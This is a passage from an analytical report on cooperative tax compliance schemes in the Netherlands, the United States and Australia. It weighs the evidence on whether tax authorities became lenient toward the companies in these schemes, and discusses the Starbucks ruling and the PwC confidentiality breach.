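In 2007 the finance ministry surveyed the companies that had signed covenants and the officials who dealt with them. Both groups were pleased, and the State Secretary decided to continue. The authority tried covenants with medium-sized businesses in 2008 and opened the scheme to all of them at the end of 2009, without a separate evaluation.

The authority hoped to reach 600,000 of the roughly 1.5 million small firms. That was too many for individual covenants, so it signed covenants with their accountants and tax advisers instead. The adviser checks a client's identity and integrity, makes sure difficult questions reach the authority early, and vouches for the quality of the return. The client signs a statement joining the adviser's covenant. The authority supervises the adviser's quality system and audits a random sample of returns.

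The number of firms in the scheme rose from 6,564 in 2010 to 33,462 in 2011, and the authority wanted at least 200,000 by 2015. Advisers told the committee that they felt pressed to bring clients into the scheme, and that the authority seemed more interested in quantity than quality. Awkwardly, the state also relies on an adviser whom the client pays. Some accountancy firms needed a licence and had a regulator monitoring their quality systems, but tax advisers needed no licence. The committee found that the authority had not made clear how it allowed for this difference.

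### The Stevens Committee

Leo Stevens, a professor of tax law at Erasmus University Rotterdam, chaired the five-member committee, which worked from November 2011 to June 2012. One member, Lisette van der Hel-van Dijk, also worked for the tax authority. The committee held round-table discussions with companies, advisers, academics and officials, and interviewed nine other Dutch supervisory bodies and auditors. It ran an internet consultation, which drew 55 responses, more than half of them from accountants and advisers. It also invited more than 3,500 tax officials to take part in a survey, and over 60 per cent did. The committee did not examine individual tax files.

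Its members praised the authority's courage in going first and thought horizontal monitoring especially suitable for very large companies, whose shareholders and regulators already demanded good internal controls. In a 2011 survey, 84 per cent of very large companies viewed it favourably and 1 per cent unfavourably. Companies valued quick answers and a fixed contact at the authority. De Widt (2017), in *Dutch horizontal monitoring*, also found that the old "them and us" relationship had given way to a more cooperative one.

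Companies could be expected to approve of quick answers and fewer audits, but the committee could not establish what the state was getting in return. It wrote that the authority appeared to be "navigating without a clear compass". The authority had started without a business case and without first measuring how well companies complied. Its targets covered the number of covenants and of control systems inspected, but not whether tax returns had improved. Meanwhile, it had lowered some of its traditional performance targets and dropped others.

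The committee then examined whether horizontal monitoring had saved time. Officials were supposed to spend less time on cooperative companies and more on the rest. In 2011 horizontal monitoring took up 51 per cent of the time they spent on very large businesses, although only 42 per cent of these businesses had a covenant or were discussing one. Each of those businesses therefore received about 40 per cent more time than each of the others. Some of the extra time probably went into start-up work, and larger companies may simply need more attention. Still, the authority could not say how many hours it had saved on the companies whose supervision it had already reduced.

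This was awkward because the authority was also cutting staff. In the Tax and Customs Administration's *Summary* of the report, the committee warned that experienced auditors might leave and that fraud could grow if the promised time for ordinary audits did not become available. It wanted the authority to show that it was using the time saved on cooperative companies to check others. More than 60 per cent of officials thought horizontal monitoring had improved compliance in the cases they handled, but only about a third had seen fewer aggressive tax structures.

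Some participants told the committee that the authority "would be prepared to incur a loss" on a company's old disputes if the company then signed a covenant. Officials had an incentive to do this, since settling old disputes was a step towards a covenant and they had targets for bringing companies into the scheme. The committee found no solid evidence of such favours, but it could not rule them out without examining individual cases, which it considered outside its task and which would have required an exemption from tax secrecy. Unlike Sir Andrew Park in Britain, it had not seen the files, so it could only ask the authority to make its procedure for settling old disputes more transparent.

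It was also concerned that officials who work closely with a company could lose their objectivity, which the authority's own staff guide called the "risk of attachment". It found no visible policy on this risk and suggested rotating staff, having colleagues review files, or separating duties.

### Do companies with covenants comply better?

At first sight, participating businesses seemed to comply better than others. In 2010 and 2011, the tax authority estimated the tax of fewer than 2 per cent of large and medium-sized participants because they had filed no return, against 4 per cent of non-participants. Participants also paid more punctually, and about 5 per cent of them lodged objections to their corporate income tax, against 7 per cent of non-participants.

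Careful companies have more reason than careless ones to sign covenants, so signatories may make fewer serious errors even if the covenants change nobody's behaviour. In an invented example, 50 careful companies each have a 20 per cent chance of making a serious error, and 50 careless companies each have a 60 per cent chance. If 40 careful companies and 10 careless ones sign, on average 28 per cent of signatories will make a serious error, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. Several people told the committee that the authority had indeed begun with companies it already knew to be compliant. Comparing AI developers that accept outside testing with those that refuse it would raise the same problem.

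Measuring compliance before and after a company joins would help, as would a control group. The authority had a good opportunity to create a control group in 2008, when local offices proposed about a hundred medium-sized businesses for the pilot. It could have chosen participants by lot from the willing businesses and compared them with those it made wait. By 2012 the committee had neither a starting measurement nor a control group.

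*Cooperative compliance programmes* (De Jonge, Siglé and colleagues, 2021) later compared large organisations inside and outside the scheme, using 394 survey responses from 2014 to 2018. It found few differences in organisational characteristics, except that larger organisations were more likely to join. This is mildly reassuring, but the selection problem is mostly about attitudes to tax, and a survey of existing members cannot show what their attitudes were before they joined.

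The best evidence comes from *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022), because it uses actual audit results. The tax authority selected 274 companies from about 7,000 of the largest Dutch businesses. An outside agency asked the people responsible for tax at each company about their relationship with the authority, the fairness of its officials, their own openness and the quality of their tax controls. Between 2014 and 2016, officials audited the companies' corporate income tax and value added tax (VAT) returns. They chose companies for research, not because a return looked suspicious, which avoids the usual bias in audit data. The final sample had 169 companies, 47 of them with covenants.

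The auditors corrected the VAT returns of 57 per cent of these companies and the income tax returns of 59 per cent. Where they corrected income tax, they added an average of €1.8 million to the company's taxable income. The researchers then estimated how each feature was related to the corrections, allowing for the other features and for such things as the company's size and complexity:

| | VAT corrections | Income tax corrections |
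|---|---|---|
| Better working relationship | No clear link | Fewer, and smaller in total |
| Better tax controls | Fewer, but no smaller in total | Fewer, but no smaller in total |
| Having a covenant | No clear link | No clear link |

Siglé and colleagues suggest that the relationship matters only for income tax because senior managers handle it and deal with the authority, while VAT mostly runs through automated systems and junior staff. They think good controls catch honest mistakes, which are numerous, but do little about deliberate avoidance, which tends to involve larger sums. They also raise the possibility that good controls help a company hide deliberate avoidance.

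The link between a good relationship and income tax corrections is fragile. The relationship had almost no correlation with the size of the corrections (−0.05, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation) until the researchers adjusted for other features, including how fair the company thought the officials were. In the adjusted analysis, companies that thought the officials fairer had more and larger income tax corrections, which the researchers could not explain. Companies that reported a good relationship usually also thought the officials fair, so 169 companies is a small sample for separating the two.

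The covenant itself made no detectable difference. Siglé and colleagues suggest that its effect may already be captured by the other measures, because companies with covenants reported better relationships, more openness and better controls. That is possible, but the unadjusted figures show no significant difference in corrections either.

Fewer corrections could mean that a company complies better or that its auditors have become lenient, so a drop in corrections doesn't rule out capture. The authority reviewed the quality of every audit, which should have limited leniency, but the reviewers were its own staff, and three of the four researchers also worked there. The researchers disclosed this, and the fact that their result was not favorable to the covenant is some evidence of independence. Having an outside body repeat a sample of the audits would be a better test.

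Earlier research had supported the scheme more than the audits did. According to a 2019 announcement by Nyenrode Business University, Maarten Siglé's doctoral thesis found that programmes like the Dutch one increased certainty for companies and reduced aggressive tax practices. In *Corporate tax compliance*, Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues (2018) found that complying out of fear of enforcement was unrelated to how aggressive organisations said they were about tax. They took their results as encouragement for strategies based on trust, but organisations may not describe their own aggressiveness accurately.

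Britain had no better evidence of what cooperation achieved. Siglé and colleagues write that tax authorities had introduced it without properly assessing its effects on revenue and compliance. They cite the Stevens Committee and a 2017 study in which De Widt and Lynne Oats compared how the Dutch and British authorities assessed companies' risks.

### The Starbucks ruling

Advance tax rulings offer a more direct test of leniency. A company can get one without a covenant, but the bargain is similar, because the company discloses information in exchange for early certainty. Rulings often apply for several years, and an official who wanted to favour a company could do more for it with one generous ruling than with years of relaxed auditing.

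In 2008 Dutch officials agreed to tax the company that roasted coffee for Starbucks in the Netherlands on a profit equal to a fixed margin on its operating costs. The company paid most of what it earned beyond that to Alki, a British partnership in the same group, as a royalty for roasting know-how. The Netherlands did not tax the royalty.

The European Commission could demand the documents, because a tax ruling that favours one company may be illegal state aid under European law. In October 2015 it decided that the Starbucks ruling was illegal aid. It thought the royalty should have been zero, since Starbucks did not charge outside roasters for similar know-how, and that the roaster was paying a Swiss company in the group too much for its coffee beans. The Commission estimated the advantage at €20 million to €30 million and ordered the Netherlands to recover it.

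The Netherlands and Starbucks challenged the decision. The General Court of the European Union annulled it in September 2019, and the Commission did not appeal. The judges accepted that the Commission could compare a ruling with the terms that independent companies would have agreed. But they held that a flaw in the method of calculation did not prove that the resulting tax was too low, and that the Commission had not shown that it was. They also held that the Commission could not judge officials by information they could not have had in 2008.

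The best-known accusation of Dutch leniency failed. But the Court found only that the Commission had not proved its case, which does not mean the tax was right. In Britain, Park could judge whether a settlement was reasonable without anyone having to prove illegality. The Starbucks case took almost four years of litigation and still did not establish what a reasonable royalty would have been.

By then the Dutch government had changed how it issued rulings. From July 2019 a central board had to approve every ruling with an international element, which made it harder for one office to be more generous than another. A company could get such a ruling only if it had real economic activity in the Netherlands and saving tax was not its only or decisive purpose. The tax authority also began to publish an anonymised summary of each ruling.

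Outsiders can use these summaries to see which kinds of arrangement the authority accepts, follow its legal reasoning, look for cases in which it seems to have treated similar facts differently, and check whether a ruling appears to meet the new conditions. But they cannot recalculate the tax from a summary, so publication guards better against bad rules and inconsistent treatment than against miscalculated tax. In the Starbucks case, they might have learned from a summary that a manufacturer earned a fixed margin and paid a royalty to a related company, which would have been enough to raise questions. They would still have needed the contracts and accounts to tell whether the royalty was too high.

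### From 2012 to 2026

The government did put money back into ordinary supervision. According to *Intensivering toezicht en invordering bij de Belastingdienst*, a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the tax authority received about €150 million a year extra from 2013 for stricter supervision and debt collection, including more company audits. The government expected this to raise additional revenue.

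The authority has also made horizontal monitoring more demanding. According to *Horizontal Monitoring Dutch Tax and Customs Administration*, a guide by the tax adviser Meijburg, companies in the revised scheme must monitor their own controls and test them with statistical samples. This partly resolves the vagueness that troubled officials in 2012, because they can repeat a sample and see whether they get the same result. They need to repeat some of the samples, because otherwise they are relying on the company's assessment of itself.

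Panteia's *Evaluatie toezicht belastingdienst*, a recent review of the authority's supervision as a whole, was fairly positive. It found high levels of compliance and trust, and concluded that measures to prevent mistakes were having an effect. It expected more data to eventually give a better picture of what each measure contributed. It also warned that the emphasis on preventing mistakes could weaken the checks made after companies file their returns.

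Parliament has a similar difficulty with tax policy in general. *Verantwoord belasten*, published by the Algemene Rekenkamer in November 2025, found gaps in the government's formal accounting for the results of its tax policy. It recommended giving parliament more information about the aims and results of taxation. For horizontal monitoring, the most useful addition would be the results of random audits of companies with and without covenants, repeated every few years.

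## The United States: agreeing a tax return before it is filed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began its own cooperative programme, the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), in 2005. IRS officials and a large company go through the year's transactions together and try to agree on their tax treatment before the company files its return. CAP is the closest tax programme in timing to pre-deployment testing, where the examiner also has to finish before a date that suits the company.

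Ordinary audits were slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013) that the largest companies had waited about 50 months on average between filing a return and the end of the audit. Appeals usually took another two or three years. In the meantime companies had to hold reserves for tax they might owe, and the IRS could go years without hearing of a new avoidance technique. An earlier scheme, dating from 2000, let companies settle single issues before filing (De Widt, Mulligan and Oats, *The US Compliance Assurance Process*, 2019). CAP extended the idea to the whole return.

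### One year in the programme

A company applies in the autumn before the tax year starts. For the 2027 tax year, the IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process* page gives a deadline of 30 October 2026 and says applicants will hear back in February 2027. The application includes a list of the tax issues the company expects and questionnaires on its cross-border activities, dealings with other companies in its group, and tax control framework.

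A company accepted into the program signs a memorandum of understanding, which it must renew every year. It promises to disclose, throughout the year, any completed transactions that could materially affect its tax, and to say how it proposes to treat them. An IRS official called an account coordinator leads the review and brings in specialists. According to *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the company helps decide what the team will look at and how large an item must be to matter, but the IRS makes the final decision.

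Suppose a manufacturer sells a factory in May. In June it tells the coordinator about the sale and explains how it calculated the taxable gain. The coordinator asks for the contract and the valuation, and disputes part of the calculation. The two sides reach a compromise and record it in an issue resolution agreement. If they settle every issue before the return is due, the company gets a full acceptance letter, which means the IRS will accept the return provided it matches the agreements and nothing undisclosed turns up later. If some issues remain open, the letter covers only the settled ones. After filing, the team checks the return against the agreements.

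The IRS has some ways to catch a company that leaves things out. Since 2010, large companies have had to attach a list of their uncertain tax positions to their returns, and the team compares this list with what the company disclosed during the year. If a company hides a transaction or keeps answering late, the IRS can return it to an ordinary audit and use all its usual legal powers.

### Lighter review for companies with good records

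When the IRS made CAP permanent in 2011, it added a preliminary phase for companies with old audits still to clear and a lighter phase, Compliance Maintenance, for the companies it trusted most. A company could enter the lighter phase after at least a year in CAP if it had good internal controls, a history of openness and few complicated issues ahead. It still had to disclose its transactions, but officials examined fewer of them and in less depth. The IRS expected most of its savings to come from this phase, which grew from 10 companies in early autumn 2012 to 44 by June 2013.

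Account coordinators told GAO that some companies might "game" the lighter review, and that they did not know how to remove a company from it. The IRS clarified its guidance in May 2013. Under the new draft, a company whose risk changed would stay under lighter review for the rest of the calendar year and could return to full review the following year. A company that went through a large merger in February, for example, would stay under lighter review for at least ten more months.

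### The two audits of 2013

The pilot started with 17 companies, which the IRS chose partly because they worked well with it and did not take aggressive tax positions. By 2012, CAP had 161 companies according to GAO and 178 according to TIGTA. GAO could not reproduce the IRS's or TIGTA's totals from the IRS's records. Either count is about 0.3% of the roughly 60,000 large corporate taxpayers that the IRS considered for audit.

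TIGTA compared 273 CAP returns with 17,214 ordinary audits that the IRS closed in the fiscal years 2007 to 2011, all of them for corporations with more than $250 million in assets:

| Average per return | CAP | Ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time from filing to the end of the audit | 8.5 months, after 15.4 months of work before filing | 39.4 months |
| IRS staff hours | 2,911 | 855 |
| Additional tax recommended | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
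| Additional tax per staff hour | $2,939 | $8,448 |

CAP was clearly faster, but it took more than three times as many staff hours, even though it was meant to free staff for other audits. The hours per return did fall, from 4,348 in 2007 to 2,450 in 2011. TIGTA worried that CAP was drawing examiners away from large companies that broke the rules and did not want to join.

The revenue comparison is less fair to CAP than it looks, because the additional tax came mostly from issues that the two sides had failed to settle before filing. When a coordinator persuaded a company to drop a bad claim before filing, the IRS recorded no gain, although 77 per cent of the hours went into this earlier work. To match ordinary audits in additional tax per hour, the work before filing would have had to add about $16 million per return in tax that the company would not otherwise have paid, and nobody knows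 whether it did.

The IRS objected that the companies in CAP were larger and needed a different kind of audit. The objection is reasonable, since about 88 per cent of them belonged to the class of very large companies that a team audits every year, and most ordinary audits concern smaller ones. TIGTA replied that it had also compared companies by asset level and type of audit and found a similar pattern. In an audit six months later, GAO found that the code staff used to record their time on CAP sometimes included other work, so it declined to analyse the hours. TIGTA's figure may therefore be too high.

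In the IRS's 2012 survey, 80 per cent of companies were satisfied with how CAP resolved issues, and 90 per cent said it had made their tax more certain. Their main complaint was that the IRS's specialists did not share the coordinators' sense of urgency. Companies paid nothing to take part, whereas the older scheme for single issues charged $50,000.

GAO found that the IRS had set seven goals for CAP but no targets for any of them. Three of the goals also had no measure, including the first, which was that companies should comply with the law. The IRS had tried comparing the taxes of companies inside and outside the programme, but it could not separate CAP's effect from other influences on a tax bill. The Dutch selection problem applies here too, since the IRS had picked well-behaved companies. The IRS agreed to the recommendations of both auditors and promised GAO an evaluation by June 2014.

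### Was the IRS lenient?

Neither audit found that officials had excused companies from tax they owed. TIGTA examined ten cases closely, visited the teams and found only minor departures from procedure. The IRS's own quality reviewers gave CAP audits an average score of 98 per cent for 2009, up from 91.8 per cent for 2006.

This is much stronger evidence that the teams followed the prescribed process than that they reached the right amount of tax, because an official can follow every step and still accept a poor argument. GAO found that the IRS filed each company's issue resolution agreements separately and did not compile them, so it could not readily tell whether it had resolved the same issue in the same way for two companies. Sir Andrew Park had asked whether the amount of each British settlement was reasonable, and neither American audit did anything comparable. Re-auditing a random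 sample of companies would have helped, but the IRS had avoided random audits of large corporations because of the burden on itself and the companies.

So the record contains no real evidence of leniency, but the IRS was not collecting the information that would have revealed it. The record doesn't show that CAP was captured or that the auditors cleared it.

Osofsky (2012), in *Some Realism About Responsive Tax Administration*, thought CAP's design was flawed because it had no meaningful penalty for failing to disclose something before filing. The ordinary penalties applied only to the return, so a company could withhold a doubtful transaction, see how the review went, and then decide whether to report it. Osofsky called this a "test-drive effect". She also criticised the IRS for reducing its monitoring of large companies as CAP grew, when she thought it should have been increasing it.

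There is some evidence against the test-drive worry. Coordinators and company tax officials told GAO that companies sometimes disclosed too much because they were afraid of losing their place. Expulsion evidently worries a company that values early certainty. It probably worries a company with a large secret less, since that company would face an ordinary audit if it confessed and might escape one if it kept quiet.

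The threat of exclusion can also make the number of appeals misleading. Companies in CAP keep their right to appeal, but the IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria* lists "frequently filing claims or requesting appeals" among the signs that a company may be unsuitable. Few appeals might then mean that the IRS decides cases well, that it gives way too easily, or that companies are reluctant to annoy it.

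### When both sides gain

Companies may like cooperation simply because it is cheaper. De Simone, Sansing and Seidman (2013), in *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?*, modelled a company and a tax authority that remain adversaries even inside a cooperative programme. The company chooses which uncertain tax claims to make, some with strong legal support and some with weak, and the authority chooses which to challenge. The company makes fewer weak claims inside the programme and the authority challenges fewer strong ones, which lowers their combined costs.

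A much simpler example, with invented figures, shows how this can work. A company has one strong claim and one weak claim, each of which would save it $10 million in tax. Each challenge costs the authority $2 million and the company $3 million. The authority always wins against the weak claim and always loses against the strong one. Under ordinary auditing, the company makes both claims, and the authority, which cannot tell them apart, challenges each three times in four. Inside the programme, the company has to disclose both. The company then drops the weak claim, knowing it would lose, and the authority accepts the strong one for the same reason. Disclosure and review cost each side $1 million.

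| Average result | Ordinary audit, each claim challenged 75% of the time | Ordinary audit, each claim challenged 50% of the time | Cooperative programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's tax on the two claims, plus its costs | $12 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| Authority's tax from the two claims, less its costs | $4.5 million | $3 million | $9 million |

Both sides gain from the programme if ordinary audits are fairly good at finding claims to challenge. If the authority challenges only half of these claims, the company does better by staying out, even though the programme would still reduce the total spent on the dispute. With these figures, the company joins only if the chance of a challenge is above about 69 per cent. The 2012 draft of the paper likewise identified socially beneficial programmes that fail because one party will not join. De Simone and colleagues also found that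 an authority's ability to spot uncertain claims makes a programme more attractive to both sides. In this example it makes the programme more attractive only to the company, because the result inside the programme is fixed. Companies may therefore lose interest in cooperating if an authority neglects its ordinary audits.

The authority's gain depends on how much it spends on the programme. In the 75 per cent case, ordinary challenges cost it $3 million on average. If the programme cost 3.4 times as much, which is TIGTA's ratio of staff hours, the authority would spend $10.2 million to collect $10 million. CAP could still be worthwhile if it saved companies enough money or discouraged enough bad claims, but the IRS had not measured either properly.

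Now suppose the officials become too friendly and accept the weak claim as well. The company pays only its $1 million in costs and is even more pleased. Satisfaction surveys would therefore look good whether the programme was honest or lenient.

### Who volunteers

Beck and Lisowsky (2014), in *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits*, found that companies with moderate reserves for uncertain tax were more likely to join CAP than those with small or large reserves. American companies must disclose these reserves in their accounts. A company with a small reserve has little uncertainty to remove by joining. A large reserve can be a sign of aggressive tax planning, and an aggressive company has more to fear from showing the IRS its transactions early.

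Hamilton (2011) summarised an earlier draft as finding that companies had strong incentives to join if they would otherwise report high tax rates or large reserves. In the published version, however, the companies with the largest reserves tended to stay away. If large reserves partly reflect aggressive planning, CAP was missing many of the companies that most needed watching.

After adjusting for who chose to join, Beck and Lisowsky found that companies in CAP reduced their reserves by about 16.5 per cent relative to companies outside. The reduction was concentrated among companies with moderate reserves. This is better evidence of a benefit to companies than the surveys, because it comes from their accounts. But it does not show whether the IRS was lenient. A company can release a reserve because the IRS has agreed that its claim was sound, because the company has given up the claim and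 paid, or because the IRS has accepted a claim that it should have fought.

### The pause and the smaller IRS

The IRS closed CAP to new companies from the 2017 tax year, when it was short of money and staff, and reopened it for 2020 with stricter admission rules. It limited the programme to publicly traded American corporations and asked applicants more about their tax controls. It also introduced a Bridge phase for low-risk companies, in which it did no review and gave no assurance for the year. Companies had little reason to like this phase. In February 2023, the IRS announced changes to it and a new pilot (IRS, 2023). The *2025 CAP Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* lists three phases: full CAP, Compliance Maintenance and Bridge Plus.

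IRS (2024) announced that eligibility would widen again for 2025, and IRS's *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2026 application period* confirms that private corporations, including foreign-owned ones, can apply. They need their own audited accounts; a parent company's accounts are not enough. If an applicant has earlier tax years still open, examiners must judge that they can reasonably finish them within 12 months of the start of the CAP year. This rule helps prevent a backlog of old disputes, but it also gives an examiner who wants a company in the programme a reason to close its old cases quickly. The Stevens Committee had worried about the same incentive in the Netherlands.

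In the first half of 2025 the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff. CAP survived, and the IRS took applications for 2026 and 2027 on the usual autumn timetable. But taking applications shows only that the programme exists. With fewer examiners, the IRS would have to review each company less thoroughly, admit fewer companies, or take staff from audits of companies outside CAP. The Internal Revenue Manual, the agency's rulebook, now provides for IRS reports on CAP's measures, but these go to an internal management office.

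## Australia: compliance agreements, evidence and a confidentiality breach

In 2008 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) began offering its largest taxpayers voluntary agreements called annual compliance arrangements. As in the Dutch covenants, the company promised sound controls and prompt disclosure in return for quick answers. The ATO also offered lower penalties and interest on mistakes, and exemption from some ordinary reviews. Each year the two sides went through the company's tax return together, and the ATO signed off on whatever it considered low-risk. It aimed to do this within five months of filing, whereas the American programme tries to settle everything before the return is filed.

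### An offer that few companies accepted

The ATO called the arrangements the centrepiece of its relations with large business. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the government for parliament, examined them after six years. Its *Annual Compliance Arrangements with Large Corporate Taxpayers* (2014) reported that only 24 taxpayers had one in July 2014, six of them government bodies, and that only 12 of the arrangements covered income tax. The ATO considered 158 taxpayers potentially suitable, though it told the auditors that 35 to 50 was a more realistic number.

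Companies that stayed out mostly blamed the cost of joining. They preferred ordinary reviews around the time of filing, which seemed to offer similar benefits for less work. This fits the model by De Simone and colleagues, in which a company compares the programme with what would happen to it outside. Companies that had joined were generally pleased, and many found the ATO less adversarial. The benefits were otherwise hard to find:

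| Expected benefit | Evidence by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Better compliance and more revenue | Little; only one ATO team reported that a company had changed its position on how to treat a transaction |
| Savings for the ATO, whose teams would eventually need about 70 per cent of their previous staff | More staff time before a company joined and some tapering afterwards; the ATO never worked out the cost |
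| Savings for the company | No overall evidence, though some companies spent less on outside advisers |
| Certainty | Better on simple matters, but the sign-off did not legally bind the ATO, and participants sought 167 formal rulings in three years |
| Early warning of tax risks | 41 income tax disclosures in 2013–14, covering transactions worth A$13.7 billion |

The auditors could not readily confirm those 41 disclosures from the ATO's records, and in many cases could not tell how officials had responded to them. For three taxpayers, the ATO could not find all the documents. These gaps matter more to the question of capture than the disappointing savings do, because nobody can check for leniency if the files do not show what officials decided. In one arrangement, the working group and the committee meant to oversee it had the same members.

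The ATO had also given up some useful checks. For income tax, it usually accepted a company's written assurance that its controls were sound. A company with an arrangement did not have to file the schedule of contestable tax positions that many other large companies did. The IRS kept a similar schedule for companies in CAP and used it to catch omissions.

More basically, ANAO noticed that the ATO had not decided whether the arrangements should improve companies' behaviour or reward companies that already behaved well. These aims require different members and different measures of success. The ATO accepted the auditors' recommendations to redesign the arrangements and to keep better records of disclosures.

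### Justified trust

From 2016 the ATO based its supervision of large companies on what it calls justified trust, which means that officials trust a company only when they have objective evidence that it paid the right amount of tax. The ATO chooses companies for review by size, so the results are not limited to those that were already keen to cooperate. A few companies still have annual compliance arrangements, but these are no longer the main part of the ATO's approach.

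The first of a review's four parts is governance, meaning the company's tax control framework. A company reaches stage 1 by showing that it has a framework, stage 2 by showing that the framework is well designed, and stage 3 by showing that the framework works in practice. Stage 3 requires tests by someone independent of the staff who run the controls. Dutch officials had struggled to say when a framework was good enough, and these stages give Australian officials a fairly clear way to decide.

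Officials then look for known risks, such as types of transaction the ATO has published warnings about, and examine large or new transactions. Finally, they compare the company's accounting profit with its tax. Suppose a company reports a profit of A$1 billion. At a tax rate of 30 per cent it would owe A$300 million, but it pays A$210 million. It explains that it deducted A$200 million of old losses, which saved A$60 million, and made a A$100 million gain that the law exempts, which saved A$30 million. These two items account for the A$90 million difference, but officials still have to check that the losses were real and that the exemption applies.

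For a high overall rating, officials must have assurance over more than 90 per cent of the company's tax. The ATO's *Top 100 income tax assurance program* (2025) also sets seven conditions. They include at least stage 2 governance, no inconsistencies in the company's schedule of contestable positions, and at least medium ratings for known risks, losses and dealings with foreign affiliates. The last condition is cooperative behaviour. As in CAP, this requirement may lead a company to give up a reasonable argument. But cooperation cannot make up for missing evidence, so the condition helps a cooperative company less than it hurts a combative one.

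The "Top 100" are the largest public and multinational businesses, and the "Top 1,000" are the next tier. ATO's *Top 1,000 income tax assurance* (2026) has the more recent figures:

| Latest rating | Top 100, June 2025 | Top 1,000, June 2026 (the 83% with a completed review) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64% | 30% |
| Medium | 19% | 59% |
| Low | 13% | 11% |
| No overall rating | 4% | – |
| Governance at stage 3 | 41% | 7% |
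| Governance at stage 2 | 40% | 52% |

In 2019 only 6 per cent of the Top 100 had a high rating. The steep rise since then could mean that companies improved, that they learned what paperwork officials wanted, or that officials became easier to please. Thirteen of the high ratings were provisional, often because the company still had work to finish. The ATO did not lower any Top 100 company's overall rating in 2025.

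In the Top 1,000, by contrast, officials do lower ratings. Among the 466 companies they had reviewed more than once, about a third of those that previously had a high rating lost it, even though the overall share with a high rating rose from 25 to 35 per cent between the last two reviews. The ATO deals with the Top 100 more closely, so it may catch problems there before they affect a rating. Closer contact could also make officials reluctant to lower ratings, and the published figures cannot separate these explanations.

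The detailed findings are more critical of companies than one would expect from a captured authority. Some companies sell Australian goods through an affiliate in another country, or buy through one, and may leave too much profit there. In 30 per cent of its reviews of these "hubs", the ATO gave a low rating or a red flag, which means likely non-compliance. In some industries, a competitor could probably guess which companies the ATO meant.

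The best measure of compliance is the tax gap, the difference between what companies pay and what they would pay if they all followed the law. *ATO estimates $2.5 billion large corporate tax gap* (Austaxpolicy) puts the gap for large corporate groups in 2014–15 at 5.8 per cent, after the ATO's audits and other action. *Share of large companies paying income tax reaches record high* (Leigh and Mulino, 2026) puts large businesses' compliance after such action at 96.3 per cent, a gap of 3.7 per cent. If the two estimates are comparable, the gap has shrunk by about a third. But the ATO makes these estimates itself. Australia also tightened its tax law in these years, so justified trust can explain only part of the improvement.

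### The PwC affair

PwC is one of the world's four largest accounting firms. Governments consult such firms on planned tax laws because the firms know how companies are likely to react. In December 2013 Peter Collins, later identified as PwC Australia's head of international tax, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury and joined its private consultations on multinational tax avoidance. The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's report *PwC* lists the planned Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law among the subjects of these consultations. The law targeted multinationals that sold to Australian customers but booked the profits abroad.

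Collins passed confidential information to colleagues, and the firm used it to market ways around the new law to multinational clients. The Senate committee found that Collins and other partners wanted to "aggressively monetise" what they had learned (Needs, 2023, *PwC partners held no regard for their obligation to confidentiality*). The committee thought this had put A$180 million of tax a year at risk.

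The law took effect in January 2016, and the ATO noticed companies avoiding it that April. Parliament of Australia's *Timeline of events relevant to the committee's inquiry into the PwC matter* shows that Collins signed a second confidentiality agreement with the Treasury on 15 April 2016 and a third in February 2018. The Treasury was still confiding in Collins almost two years after the ATO noticed the avoidance.

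Part of the reason was tax secrecy. The ATO used its legal powers to get PwC's internal emails, but the law strictly limited what it could do with taxpayer information, and it believed it could not tell the Treasury what the emails contained. It could inform the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers and disciplines tax advisers, and did so in 2020. PwC also caused delay by obstructing the ATO's investigation. Secrecy rules are partly meant to encourage companies to speak frankly to the tax authority, but here they kept one part of the government from warning another about an adviser it was still consulting.

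The Board found that Collins had unlawfully disclosed confidential information. The Canberra Times' *Classic PwC playbook* reports that the Board banned Collins from practising as a tax agent for two years. The ban became public in January 2023, almost seven years after the ATO first noticed the avoidance. It made Collins look like the main culprit until May, when the Board gave parliament internal emails involving 63 people. Some of them may not have known that the information was confidential, but the leak had clearly spread well beyond one partner. Within weeks the Treasury referred the matter to the police.

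The Senate committee's first report, in June 2023, covered the breach and PwC's response. Its second, *PwC* (2024), returned to the cover-up and examined relations between the ATO and the Board. PwC had meanwhile commissioned the law firm Linklaters to investigate its overseas partners. According to The Canberra Times, Linklaters cleared them of using the information for commercial gain, and PwC disciplined six executives for not asking enough questions. PwC's global office refused to release the Linklaters report even to the head of PwC Australia, so the senators could not check how Linklaters reached this conclusion.

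Parliament changed the law in 2024 to let the ATO and the Board tell the Treasury about suspected breaches of confidence by advisers. It also gave the Board more time to investigate and raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax-avoidance schemes roughly a hundredfold. The power to share information would have been the most useful of these changes in 2016, since the Treasury could have stopped consulting Collins.

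PwC's conduct is better described as abuse of access than as capture. PwC did act deliberately, for money and against the public interest, as in capture, but Carpenter and Moss also require policy to move towards the industry. Here the anti-avoidance law took effect, and the ATO went after companies that tried to get around it. The case would be much closer to capture if Collins had persuaded the Treasury to leave gaps in the law for PwC to sell to its clients, but the findings concern leaks of the government's plans. Rotating officials or separating negotiators from deciders would not have helped, while limits on what a consulted firm may do with its knowledge might have. The same concern arises when AI developers learn how testers work.

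### Judges for the settlements

Since the mid-2010s the ATO has asked former Federal Court judges to review its largest settlements. A judge reads the file soon after the settlement and says whether it was fair and reasonable. Sir Andrew Park did a similar review in Britain, but the ATO's programme is permanent, whereas HMRC gave the permanent job to one of its own commissioners. The ATO started with three judges, and its *Independent Assurance of Settlements program* now lists five judges and 84 reviewed settlements.

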